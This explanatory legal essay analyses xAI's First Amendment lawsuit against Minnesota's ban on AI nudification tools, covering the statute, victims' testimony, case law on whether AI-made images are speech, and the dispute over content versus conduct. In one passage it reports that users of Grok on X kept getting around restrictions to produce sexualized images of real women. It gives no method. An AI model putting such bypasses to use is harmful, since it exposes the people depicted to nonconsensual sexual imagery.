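# xAI's First Amendment Challenge to Minnesota's Ban on AI Nudification Tools

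## Minnesota's ban, Grok Imagine and the lawsuit

*X.AI LLC v. Ellison* is a lawsuit in federal court in Minnesota over the first US state law to ban "nudification" tools, which are websites, apps and other software that turn an ordinary picture of a real person into a realistic fake nude. xAI is Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company and has been part of SpaceX, his rocket company, since February 2026. It develops the chatbot Grok and Grok Imagine, which generates and edits images and video from plain-language instructions. On 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, xAI sued Minnesota's Attorney General, Keith Ellison, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The ban is on hold because a federal appeals court granted xAI an injunction on 2 October 2026, as MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified'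 photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

### How the law came about

The law came about because a Minnesota man made pornographic images and videos from photos of about 80 women he knew. Jessica Guistolise, who had considered him a close friend for over 20 years, learned in June 2024 that he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account. She and two of the other women, Molly Kelley and Megan Hurley, testified before a Minnesota House committee on 19 February 2026. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office recounts their testimony in its brief defending the ban, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Guistolise was afraid to leave her house for weeks. Kelley, whose husband had counted the man as his best friend, was six months pregnant when she found out, and stopped going to work because she did not know where the images were. Hurley, who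 told the committee that she had never taken or exchanged a nude picture, missed two months of work and went into debt while she recovered and helped identify and notify the other women.

Kelley also found that she had no one to sue. The Minnesota Legislature's 2023 law on sexual deepfakes, *Chapter 58--H.F.No. 1370*, covers sharing them without consent, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-made ones. By Kelley's account, the man had kept the pictures on his own computer, so neither law applied. The state's "revenge porn" law did not apply either, since nothing indicated ill intent, and possessing the images was not a crime because none of the women was a minor. The 19th reports this in *Minnesota passes the nation's first ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Hurley, however, testified that convincing images of her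 are online "for forever". This difference matters to the lawsuit because if the pictures never left one computer, only a law against making them could have helped, whereas laws against sharing would reach at least some of what Hurley described.

Kelley took the problem to Erin Maye Quade, a Democratic state senator. Representative Jessica Hanson became chief author of the House bill, House File 1606. It was introduced on 26 February 2025, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Minnesota signed Act prohibiting access to nudification technology* (2026).

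The Senate's companion bill originally took its definition of "intimate part" from the 2023 deepfake law (Minnesota Legislature, 2025). In March, a committee version replaced this with the broader definition in the state's sexual-contact statute (Minnesota Legislature, 2025). The first draft also covered only altered images and required them to meet just one of two tests for nudification. The committee version added generated images and required both tests to be met. The final law kept all three changes. The broader definition of "intimate part" underlies one of xAI's main complaints, that the ban reaches pictures with no nudity in them.

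Besides the three women's accounts, the House committee heard from RAINN, which runs the National Sexual Assault Hotline and was a main force behind the bill. RAINN said that over 24 million people had used nudify apps in a single month, and that sixteen such websites had drawn 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. These figures come from an advocate for the bill and cover services built for nudification, not general image tools like xAI's. Other handouts described boys who had nudified their classmates and a Minnesota school employee who had made sexual abuse images of children in his care. At a second hearing, on 26 March, RAINN presented a study of a general tool, an AI image editor that an unnamed "prominent social media site" had recently launched.

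The House passed the bill on 23 April 2026 by 132 votes to 1. The one opponent, Republican Drew Roach, called the images "vile" but objected that the bill targeted software and its makers instead of the people who commit the abuse. He added that it would not stop anyone who knew how to nudify a picture unaided. Hanson answered that creating the images is the root of the problem, and that existing law is too weak to catch many perpetrators. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *Ban on nudification technology passes House by wide margin* records the exchange, which resembles the dispute now in court over whether a state may regulate the tool or must pursue the person who misuses it.

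Six days later the Senate voted 65 to 0 while survivors who had campaigned since early 2025 watched, according to RAINN's *Minnesota Legislature Passes Bill to Ban Nudification Apps* (2026). That brought the legislature's total to 197 votes for and one against, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge denies X.AI's attempt to stop Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Governor Tim Walz signed the bill on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August.

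### What the statute prohibits

The ban is a single new section of Minnesota's statutes, § 325E.91, and the official text is the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*. Anyone who "owns or controls" a website, application, program or other service must not allow a user to access, download or use it to nudify an image or video, and must not nudify one on a user's behalf. A separate clause forbids anyone to advertise or promote a service that does either.

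A user who requests a fake nude is not liable under the two main prohibitions. If a man uploads a photograph of a colleague and a website returns a fake nude, only the website's owner has violated the ban, though the man may have broken other laws.

"Nudify" has a two-part definition, and an image must meet both parts:

- Someone has altered or generated the image to show an intimate part that an original, unaltered image of an identifiable individual did not show.
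- The result is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that individual.

A person counts as identifiable if anyone, including the person depicted, can recognize them from the image, or if personal information displayed with it identifies them. "Intimate part" includes the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. The ban therefore covers a photograph of a real woman in a winter coat that software has turned into a convincing picture of her with bare breasts. It does not cover a crude cartoon made from the same photograph, because the cartoon fails the realism test, or a nude of an invented person, because it depicts no identifiable individual. Many other cases are harder to decide, such as an image of a real politician without a shirt.

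The prohibitions do not apply where the service requires the user's "technical skill" to nudify an image, which means a "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" by a human who directs, shapes or controls the output. The exemption protects conventional editing software such as Photoshop. RAINN's policy counsel told The 19th that the group had consulted technology companies to avoid unintended effects on general products. The law therefore bars a company from letting a user nudify a photograph by typing a sentence, but does not stop an artist from producing an identical picture by hand.

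The Attorney General can enforce the ban by seeking a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can also sue the company for up to three times the actual damages, including damages for mental anguish, as well as punitive damages, attorney fees and a court order to stop. A court can hear a case if either side resides in Minnesota, so a company based elsewhere can still face a case there. Penalties go toward services for crime victims. Legislators revised the grant arrangements in a later act of the same session, according to *Act Summary*, the House research department's guide to the law (Davis and Pampuch, 2026).

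The final clause preserves section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. The text has no exception for people who agree to have their own picture altered, or for journalism, art or medicine. It also does not require the Attorney General to prove that the company knew what the user was doing.

### Grok Imagine and xAI's own rules

Grok Imagine is a general-purpose tool, as xAI stresses in its complaint. People use it to make coloring pages, restore old family photographs and produce advertisements for candles. A user types a request, with or without supplying a picture, and gets the result in seconds. xAI writes that it designed the tool "so that anyone can use it". Minnesota's lawyers see that ease of use as the danger, because nudifying a neighbor takes no more skill than making a coloring page. It also puts most ordinary use of Grok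 Imagine outside the technical-skill exemption.

xAI's rules already forbid users from "nudifying real persons", according to a declaration it filed with the court. The company penalizes and bans users who break the rule, and has started to sue some of them. In its appeal, MPR News reported, it described "rigorous protections" against nudified or sexualized images of real people. These protections have not always held. After the social network X let its users generate images with Grok for free in December 2025, they produced sexualized pictures of women on a scale that outside researchers put in the millions, and The 19th reported that users kept finding ways around the restrictions X then introduced.

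xAI's complaint cites 50,000 suspended accounts, 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material), and 244 arrests, all in 2026. xAI presents these numbers as proof of its diligence, while the state treats them as xAI's own measure of how much illegal material Grok Imagine produces. The totals alone cannot settle the dispute because they do not separate attempts that xAI's filters blocked from images that users obtained.

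xAI bans nudification itself, but it is challenging Minnesota's ban over how the law defines nudification and whom it penalizes. The state's definition is wider than the usual sense of the word, so a realistic picture of a clothed man edited to show him in swimming trunks may count. xAI's own rules punish a user who evades a filter, while Minnesota's law would penalize xAI, even if it had tried to prevent the image. The company argues that this threatens "AI providers whose terms of service prohibit nudification and who enforce those terms". xAI can switch off the relevant editing feature selectively, which the state cites as evidence that compliance would cost little.

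### The First Amendment terms

The First Amendment bars the government, including state governments, from abridging the freedom of speech. "Speech" ordinarily includes photographs, films and drawings as well as words. Courts presume that speech is protected unless it falls within one of a few exceptions that the Supreme Court has recognized.

Obscenity is one such exception. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), sexual material is obscene only if it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Nudity by itself does not meet that test. Child pornography, now often called child sexual abuse material (CSAM), is another exception. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court held that states may ban sexual depictions of children even when the material is not obscene. A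 realistic fake of an adult standing naked may therefore fall under neither exception, however much it harms the person depicted, and much of the lawsuit is about such pictures.

A state can regulate protected speech, but how hard that is depends largely on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of what is said or shown. A city's ban on all loudspeakers after ten at night is content-neutral, while a ban only on loudspeakers used to criticize the mayor is content-based.

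Content-based laws generally face strict scrutiny. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest, meaning one of the highest importance, and does so by the least restrictive means. If another measure would restrict less speech and protect people at least as well, the law fails. Only a few laws survive this test. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny. The state then needs only a substantial interest that it would advance less effectively without the law, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law can pass this test even if a somewhat less restrictive alternative exists. Much of the argument in *X.AI v. Ellison* is about which test applies.

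A challenger can also contest either particular applications of a law or the whole law. In an as-applied challenge, it argues that the state may not use the law against it in particular circumstances, for instance to fine xAI over a satirical picture of a shirtless senator. If it wins, the rest of the law survives. In a facial challenge, it argues that the whole law is invalid. The Supreme Court restated the test for speech cases in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The challenger must show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional, judged against its plainly legitimate ones. Lawyers call such a law overbroad. Under this test, xAI has the burden of comparing applications such as the satirical picture with applications such as sexual images of children.

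### What xAI claims and what it concedes

The complaint has a single count, under the First Amendment. xAI challenges the ban both on its face and as applied to itself, and is suing Ellison in his official capacity because he enforces it. xAI filed the complaint with an emergency motion for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while the lawsuit is decided. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the motion sought to bar enforcement "against xAI" before 1 August.

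xAI does not defend nonconsensual nudes. In its supporting memorandum it grants that Minnesota wants to guard people against real harm and has "a legitimate interest in prohibiting the dissemination" of artificial nude images of real people without their consent. The Attorney General's Office treats this as an admission that the state's interest is compelling. The words it quotes are more guarded than that. "Legitimate" is a weaker term than "compelling" in constitutional law, and xAI speaks of disseminating the images, while the ban applies when a tool makes them. xAI in fact argues that creating an image and spreading it involve different state interests. Minnesota replies that the injury to a person's dignity and privacy occurs at the moment of nudification, and that Grok Imagine in any case delivers the picture to the user who asked for it.

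xAI argues that the images people make with Grok Imagine are protected speech, apart from those within the recognized exceptions, and that a law restricting the tool restricts that speech. It says the ban is content-based, and must therefore pass strict scrutiny, because it singles out images by what they show. According to xAI, the ban fails this test because it covers pictures without nudity, pictures with political or artistic value and pictures whose subjects consented, and because it punishes companies regardless of fault. xAI says Minnesota could instead rely on its 2023 deepfake law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which target the people who spread the images. It also contends that the ban's overreach is large enough for the company to invoke its users' rights as well as its own and have the whole law struck down.

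Minnesota disputes almost every step of xAI's argument. It argues that xAI supplies a tool and does not itself speak, so the company has no First Amendment interest of its own and cannot assert the rights of users whose conduct it claims to forbid. The state adds that the ban would survive either level of scrutiny, because laws against sharing apply only after the image exists.

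## Are AI-made images, and the tool that makes them, protected speech?

xAI's complaint runs together three claims: that a finished AI image is speech, that making the image is speech, and that the First Amendment also protects a company that supplies the tool. Courts have long accepted the claim about finished images, and they have gone some way toward accepting the claim about making them. There is much less authority for the claim about suppliers. That is the one xAI most needs, because Minnesota's ban penalizes the companies behind the tools and not their users.

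### The finished image

xAI argues that many of the finished images the ban covers are protected speech, because pictures are protected unless a recognized exception applies, and these images may not fall under any exception.

Pictures are well established as a form of speech. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not compel a web designer to make wedding websites for same-sex couples. The majority treated the websites as pure speech because they would contain original words and images, and it listed pictures, films, paintings and drawings among the forms of speech that the First Amendment covers.

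Using a computer to make the picture does not change this. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show children in sexual situations, including computer-generated images that involved no real child. A separate ban on altering innocent photographs of real children stayed in force because the challengers had not contested it. More recently, a court blocked much of a California law against deceptive election material, including AI-generated images of candidates. In an interview for MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Minnesota, said he thought Minnesota's law would be easier to defend than California's, which restricted political speech.

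The Minnesota Attorney General's Office comes closest to disputing that the images are speech when it argues that nudity is not "inherently expressive". The phrase comes from Supreme Court cases about whether a city or state could require nude dancers to wear something. A photograph or drawing is already a medium of expression, so those cases have little bearing on it. The office also argues that nonconsensual sexual images are "constitutionally unprotected", citing *State v. Casillas* (2020), but this overstates the decision. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's law against sharing private sexual images because the law passed strict scrutiny, a test the court would not have needed to apply if the images had no protection.

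If a fake nude of a colleague counts as protected speech, Minnesota has to justify its law, but *Casillas* also shows that it may be able to do so.

### Making the image

A law that stops people from making a picture also stops them from showing it, so it suppresses the picture at least as completely as a law against display would. On this argument, if the finished picture is protected, making it must be protected too.

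The Supreme Court came close to saying this in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Video game companies had challenged a California law against selling or renting violent games to minors. The Court struck the law down, holding that games communicate ideas just as books and films do. It added in a footnote that it "makes no difference" whether a law applies to creating, distributing or consuming speech. The footnote closely fits xAI's argument, but California's law concerned the sale of finished games, so the Court did not have to rule on creating them.

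*Sorrell v. IMS Health*, decided four days earlier, concerned records of which drugs each doctor prescribed. Pharmacies sold these records to data companies, whose reports helped drug makers target their sales pitches. Vermont restricted the sale and use of the records for marketing. The Court struck down the restrictions and wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech. The decision is useful to xAI because pharmacies accumulated the records while filling prescriptions, not to express an idea. But the Court left open whether such data might deserve an exception to the rule that information is speech, since Vermont's law singled out particular speakers and messages and would have failed anyway.

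The closest precedent may be a Minnesota case, *Ness v. City of Bloomington* (2021). A resident wanted to film activity around a mosque and a neighboring park, but a city ordinance prohibited recording children in parks without a parent's consent. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court now hearing xAI's appeal, applied *Brown* and held that taking photographs and recording video were themselves protected. It ruled that the city could not enforce the ordinance against the filming she planned.

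The court in *Ness* protected the resident's filming as a step toward informing the public about a local controversy. That reasoning would cover a satirist who generates a picture of a senator to publish it, but not the man who made fake pornography of about 80 women and, by one victim's account, kept it on his own computer. xAI could answer that the footnote in *Brown* draws no such distinction, and that a sketchbook is speech even if only the artist ever sees it. The claim that making images is protected is therefore strong for people who mean to publish them but less certain for people who do not.

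### Whose speech is an image made from one line of text?

It is less obvious who is speaking in an AI-made image than in a painting. Someone who paints a satirical portrait decides where every brushstroke goes, but a Grok Imagine user can ask for a politician in a boxing ring, one of xAI's own examples, and leave the pose, lighting and crowd to the software. Kosseff told MPR News that the speaker could be the technology company, the person who writes the prompt or the person who receives the result. He expects courts to settle on some combination of the three and thinks clear guidance will take years.

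The person who writes the prompt is usually the best candidate for the speaker. The First Amendment does not require skill or even originality. Someone who photocopies another person's leaflet and hands out the copies is speaking, even though a machine made them. The user who asked for the boxing politician had an idea and got a picture that conveys it. The argument that the user is the speaker is weaker when the user asks only for "something funny" and the software supplies the joke as well as the drawing.

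Nudification requests are rarely vague in this way. The user picks the person and asks for the nudity, the two things Minnesota's law is about, and the software fills in the rest. This makes it easier to call the image the user's expression, but also harder for the user to blame the software.

xAI has a weaker claim to be the speaker of any particular image. The designer in *303 Creative* also worked to her customers' instructions, and the Court said that combining her speech with theirs did not cost her its protection. But she was going to design each website herself. Nobody at xAI composes or approves a picture that reaches a user a few seconds after the request.

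People might have a right to receive AI output even though an AI system has no rights, by analogy to *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law that had the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the addressees' right to receive the material, not on any right of the foreign governments and publishers that sent it. The person who receives an image from Grok Imagine is usually the one who requested it, so this theory adds little to the user's claim to be speaking, except where the prompt was so vague that the user can hardly claim the image as their own speech.

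### What courts have said about AI output

The best-known American ruling on AI output is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. She sued the app's maker for wrongful death. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words and that product-liability law did not apply because the app was a service. Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument (Stanger and Schneier, 2026, *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*).

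Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage of the case, to hold that chatbot output is speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She left the question open, so a company with a better explanation could get a different result. Her ruling, made as a trial judge in Florida, also does not bind courts in Minnesota. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites the case for a narrower point, that a court can treat an AI app as a product even though its characters converse with users.

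A factual difference also favors xAI. It is hard to call a chatbot's replies the user's speech because the user has not specified them, but someone who uses Grok Imagine describes the picture in advance.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt a year before *Garcia*, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The majority wrote that a social media company makes expressive choices when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to show. Barrett agreed, but in a separate opinion she questioned whether a human being with First Amendment rights would still be making an expressive choice if the company's owners handed those decisions to an AI tool.

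In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled in a case about the personalized feeds that social media companies assemble by algorithm. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Edward Davila refused to block a state law challenged by companies including Meta and TikTok. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes the decision for protecting a platform when it blocks speech but not when it recommends speech. The comparison with Grok Imagine is loose because a feed arranges posts that other people have written, while an image generator produces something new.

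More rulings are likely. The parents of a sixteen-year-old have sued OpenAI over his suicide, and the company's answer invokes the First Amendment, according to Stanger and Schneier. In Florida, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the university shooting that killed her husband. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

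The Minnesota case may produce an answer sooner. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, writes that the dispute may soon clarify some of the limits on the government's power to regulate AI. But District Judge Donovan Frank, who is hearing the case, called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

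### The scholarly dispute

Legal scholars disagree about whether speech needs a human speaker. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that AI output deserves protection even though AI programs have no rights. They give some weight to the rights of the companies that create the programs, but more to the rights of users, who may want to receive information or use the programs to create their own speech.

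Peter Salib argues the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). In his view, nobody with First Amendment rights communicates anything when an AI system generates text or an image. He reasons that the system has no rights, that its developer built it to produce almost any message and has not endorsed the particular one it generates, and that the user is no more the author of the output than someone who asks another person a question is the author of the answer. Salib accepts that regulating AI can hinder people from speaking or listening, and that the First Amendment then offers some protection, though less than it gives to speech itself.

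Salib's argument is more convincing for answers than for pictures made to order. A student who asks a chatbot what caused the First World War does not know what the answer will be, but a user who uploads a photograph and asks for the same person in a swimsuit knows quite well what the picture will show. Salib's point about developers still applies fully to xAI, because the company does not endorse the nudified pictures that users make and forbids them in its rules.

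Commentators continued this dispute in 2026. Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom argues in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) that AI output is speech, not conduct. One of his reasons is that the government could otherwise decide what AI systems may tell people. A state might, for instance, forbid chatbots to criticize its governor. Stanger and Schneier argue that only humans have rights and that people must answer for the machines they build. They point out that OpenAI claims First Amendment protection in the same court filing in which it says it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy.

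These views are easier to reconcile in the Minnesota case than they seem. Stanger and Schneier's principle rules out a free-speech right for Grok but not for a cartoonist who uses Grok Imagine, since the cartoonist is human. Barthold's fear of government control over ideas is compelling for political satire but much less so for a fake nude of a classmate. Neither view settles whether the company that supplies the tool has rights of its own.

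### Supplying the tool

xAI's argument for protecting the supplier runs as follows:

1. People have a First Amendment right to make images that fall outside the recognized exceptions.
2. Many of them need a tool such as Grok Imagine to do so.
3. A state may not suppress speech indirectly by burdening the means of producing it.
4. A law that penalizes a company for supplying the tool therefore restricts speech, and has to meet First Amendment standards.

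xAI cites *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) for the point about indirect burdens. Minnesota had taxed the paper and ink that publications used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. Only a few large publishers paid the tax, and the Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck the tax down because, although the state had not censored any articles, a tax that singles out the press gives a government a way to threaten it. xAI compares its users' reliance on an image generator to a newspaper's reliance on ink and paper.

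xAI also cites *Murdock v. Pennsylvania* (1943), in which Jehovah's Witnesses successfully challenged a license tax on going door to door with religious literature, and *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), on limits to campaign contributions and spending. In both cases the state burdened something that people needed in order to speak.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answers that the challengers in all these cases were themselves speakers. The newspaper published articles, the Witnesses preached, and *Buckley* was about the expression of candidates and their contributors. The office argues that xAI only supplies a platform on which others may speak. It adds that xAI does not seem to claim that offering Grok Imagine to the public is itself expression, as taping a peace symbol to an American flag was in *Spence v. Washington* (1974).

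The state is right about those cases, but its distinction has more to do with who may challenge the ban, and whether xAI may assert its users' rights, than with whether the ban restricts speech. Suppose Minnesota had fined ink makers, rather than newspapers, whenever a newspaper used their ink to print a cartoon of the governor. The newspapers would have suffered much the same injury, and few people would call the law a regulation of ink, but it would be uncertain whether an ink maker could bring the case. Courts have also allowed booksellers and cinema owners to rely on the First Amendment although they wrote and filmed nothing. However, they choose which finished works to offer, which xAI does not do with images that users have yet to request.

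The comparison with the ink tax also has a weakness on the other side. The tax applied to paper and ink whatever a newspaper printed, so it made all of its journalism more expensive. Minnesota's ban does not apply to the coloring pages, candle advertisements and most of the other images made with Grok Imagine. But unlike the ink tax, the ban depends on what a picture shows, which may make it harder to justify.

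### What xAI calls Grok Imagine

xAI would not need the analogy with ink if it were a speaker in its own right, and in another lawsuit it says that it is. In April 2026 it sued to block a Colorado law that will require developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026), xAI calls developing an AI model an "expressive act" and says Colorado would force it to alter Grok's training data and instructions to match the state's views on fairness and race. The argument covers every choice xAI makes in developing Grok, starting with the selection of training data, as PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* reports. Stanger and Schneier add that xAI describes Grok's outputs as protected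 speech.

The argument has outside support. Kosseff thinks companies "clearly" have First Amendment rights in expressive technology. A commentary from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, relies on *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995). In that case, the Supreme Court held that the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade could exclude a group whose message they did not want to convey. Although the organizers had no single message of their own, the Court said they did not lose their rights by combining many voices. Cato argues that AI tools combine voices in the same way, and notes that Justice Elena Kagan relied on *Hurley* in *Moody*.

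In Minnesota, xAI instead calls Grok Imagine a "tool" and a "product", and its output "images and videos that users create". The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes these words and argues that, if users create the images, xAI merely helps them. The office also argues that the company has not identified anything expressive about Grok Imagine apart from what users ask it for. The state repeated in its motion to dismiss that xAI has no relevant First Amendment interest, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026).

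xAI can reconcile the two descriptions up to a point. A company might express its views through the way it builds a model and still regard each picture as the work of the user who requested it. However, xAI would then have to show that the nudification ban interferes with the company's own views, and this is difficult. In Colorado it objects to changing Grok in ways it does not want. In Minnesota the state is telling it to prevent images that its rules already prohibit. xAI has a better argument about images that the ban may cover but that it would be happy to allow, such as a clothed man edited into swimming trunks. There, at least, the state would be overriding a choice that the company has made.

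Claiming the images as its own would also be risky for xAI. The Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two publishers through the AI summaries above its search results. Techdirt reports that the court held Google directly responsible because it considered the summaries Google's own content. That case was decided under German law, and an American court would not have to follow its reasoning. But if xAI told one court that Grok's images were its own speech, it could expect people depicted in fake nudes to quote the statement in another. xAI distances itself from the abuse by saying that users create the images, but that also weakens its claim to be speaking.

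### The state's cases on functional technology

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office relies on several cases about software, devices and websites to argue that a law can regulate a tool without regulating speech. It says the courts in these cases looked at what a technology does, not at what people might express with it. Some of these technologies are much more like an image generator than others.

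*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) was about DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption from DVDs. Film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine who had posted the program online. The federal appeals court in New York held that computer code can be speech, since programmers read it and learn from it. But it upheld an order to take DeCSS down, because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock a DVD, a "functional capability" that is not speech. Like DeCSS, Grok Imagine carries out a task almost instantly for people who could not do it themselves, but it creates a new picture rather than giving access to a film that a studio had already made. The court in *Corley* also applied intermediate scrutiny, so the case does not show that a law about functional software escapes the First Amendment altogether.

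*Green v. Department of Justice* (2024) concerned the same federal copyright law, which prohibits both breaking digital locks and supplying the means to break them. The challengers were a computer security researcher and an inventor who wanted to sell a device for recording and altering digital video. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected their attempt to have the law struck down as a whole. It compared the trade in such devices to selling lock picks to people who break into bookstores, and said that selling the lock picks isn't expression even though reading the books is. But a lock pick only gives access to books that somebody else has written. An image generator is more like a machine that prints new books, and a court would be very unlikely to treat a ban on printing presses as merely a rule about machinery.

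The court in *Green* also considered a teacher who wants to show a class an extract from a DVD. The law would stop the teacher from copying the extract with decryption software, but the class could still watch the scene on an ordinary player. Minnesota similarly argues that an adult who wants a nude photo of herself can take one, and that a satirist who wants an image of a shirtless politician can use Photoshop. This argument works well for the adult with a camera but less well for a satirist who can't use Photoshop, because convincing photo editing takes far more skill than playing a DVD.

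*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) concerned computer code for making guns on a 3D printer. By Minnesota's account, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia found that the code was not expressive. Of the cases the state cites, this is the least similar to xAI's. Running that code produces a gun, which nobody claims is speech, while running Grok Imagine produces a picture. The decision would help Minnesota if xAI argued that Grok Imagine's code was speech simply because it is code, but it does not address the argument that the code produces speech.

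The state's phrase that tools for others' communication are "not content in and of themselves" comes from *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019). A man had used a social website to find a drug dealer, and died after taking heroin laced with fentanyl. His mother sued the website's owner, partly because the site had recommended discussion groups to him and notified him of replies. The federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for the owner under section 230, the federal liability shield for online services, not under the First Amendment. The comparison is also weak, because the website passed on messages that its users had written, while Grok Imagine produces the image itself. If Minnesota persuaded a court that Grok Imagine only conveys content from its users, xAI could try to claim section 230's protection, which the nudification ban expressly preserves.

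The state also cites a California ruling, in litigation over teenagers' addiction to social media, that distinguishes a tool for manipulating content from the content itself. Manipulating content sounds much more like photo editing than unlocking a DVD does. But this ruling also comes from a lawsuit about harmful products, and a court that lets people sue over a product's design has not necessarily decided that a state may forbid the pictures people make with it.

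None of these technologies made new pictures at a user's request. The cases give Minnesota good support for arguing that a technology is not speech merely because people use it in connection with speech, but much less for arguing that a law about an image generator's output regulates only a machine.

### A camera, Photoshop, an image generator and an undressing app

Minnesota's reasoning would also apply to cameras. A photographer points the camera and presses a button, and the device does the rest. The camera's maker expresses nothing in its customers' photographs, so on the state's reasoning it would have no First Amendment interest if the state banned cameras that could photograph police officers. Yet such a ban would clearly restrict speech, whoever was entitled to challenge it. A nudification tool does differ from a camera, because it invents a body and attaches it to a real person,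 while a camera records what was in front of it. That difference matters a great deal to what harm the state may prevent, but it doesn't determine whether a picture is speech.

Photoshop creates a different problem for the state. The ban's technical-skill exemption protects it, but conventional editing software is as much a "functional tool" as Grok Imagine. If that were enough to put a tool outside the First Amendment, the First Amendment would not stop the legislature from withdrawing the exemption. The better reason to treat the two differently is that software that requires an expert cannot produce fake nudes on the same scale as software that requires only a written sentence. That difference gives a court a reason to find the law justified, but it doesn't show that no speech is involved. The difference is also shrinking, because Photoshop can now alter pictures in response to written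 instructions.

The state argues that a Photoshop satire "could more easily be identified as fake", but this may not be true of a skilled editor's work. The ban's realism test would exclude an obviously fake image whether it was made with Photoshop or Grok Imagine.

Whether a general image generator's output is protected speech depends on the request. A user who asks for a picture of a politician in a boxing ring has a strong free-speech claim. A user who asks for a nude of a fourteen-year-old classmate has none, because the First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children. A request for a private fake nude of an adult colleague is harder. Existing law gives no clear reason to deny that the image is speech, though there are powerful reasons to restrict it. The company's position is much the same in all three cases, because it built the tool but did not choose the picture.

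The state's case is strongest against an app built only to undress people. RAINN told legislators that such services advertise with slogans like "Undress Any Girl You Want". Their output consists of pictures, just as Grok Imagine's does, so the claim about finished images still has some force. But the supplier is in a much weaker position because its product has hardly any other use, which makes the comparison with lock picks more apt. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office also cites decisions that upheld bans on advertising drug paraphernalia.

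Minnesota wants courts to view Grok Imagine the same way. It argues that nudification technology is so closely tied to illegal material that it may have no legitimate uses. That is a fair description of an undressing app, but not of a program that also restores family photographs. The state replies that it has banned a capability, not the whole program, and that xAI admits it can selectively turn off the relevant image-editing feature. The strength of this reply depends on what else xAI would have to turn off. If xAI can block realistic nudity without affecting other editing, the ban treats Grok Imagine much like an undressing app inside a larger product. But if the only reliable way to comply is to stop Minnesotans from editing photographs of people, the ban also prevents them from making many pictures that the state has no reason to suppress.

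## Does the ban regulate content or conduct?

This question may decide the case, because the answer determines which test the ban has to pass and which side has to prove what. A court could treat the ban in one of three ways:

- As a rule about conduct that expresses nothing. The court would presume that the ban is valid, and xAI would have to show that it has no rational basis.
- As a content-neutral limit on speech. Minnesota would have to justify the ban under intermediate scrutiny, but the court would defer to the legislature's reasonable judgments about what works.
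- As a content-based limit on speech. The court would presume that the ban is unconstitutional, and Minnesota would have to show that it passes strict scrutiny.

The level of scrutiny matters most for xAI's argument that Minnesota could rely on its 2023 deepfake law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act instead. Under strict scrutiny, Minnesota has to prove that those laws would protect people less well than the ban does. Under intermediate scrutiny, it would be enough on this point for the ban to add to the protection those laws provide.

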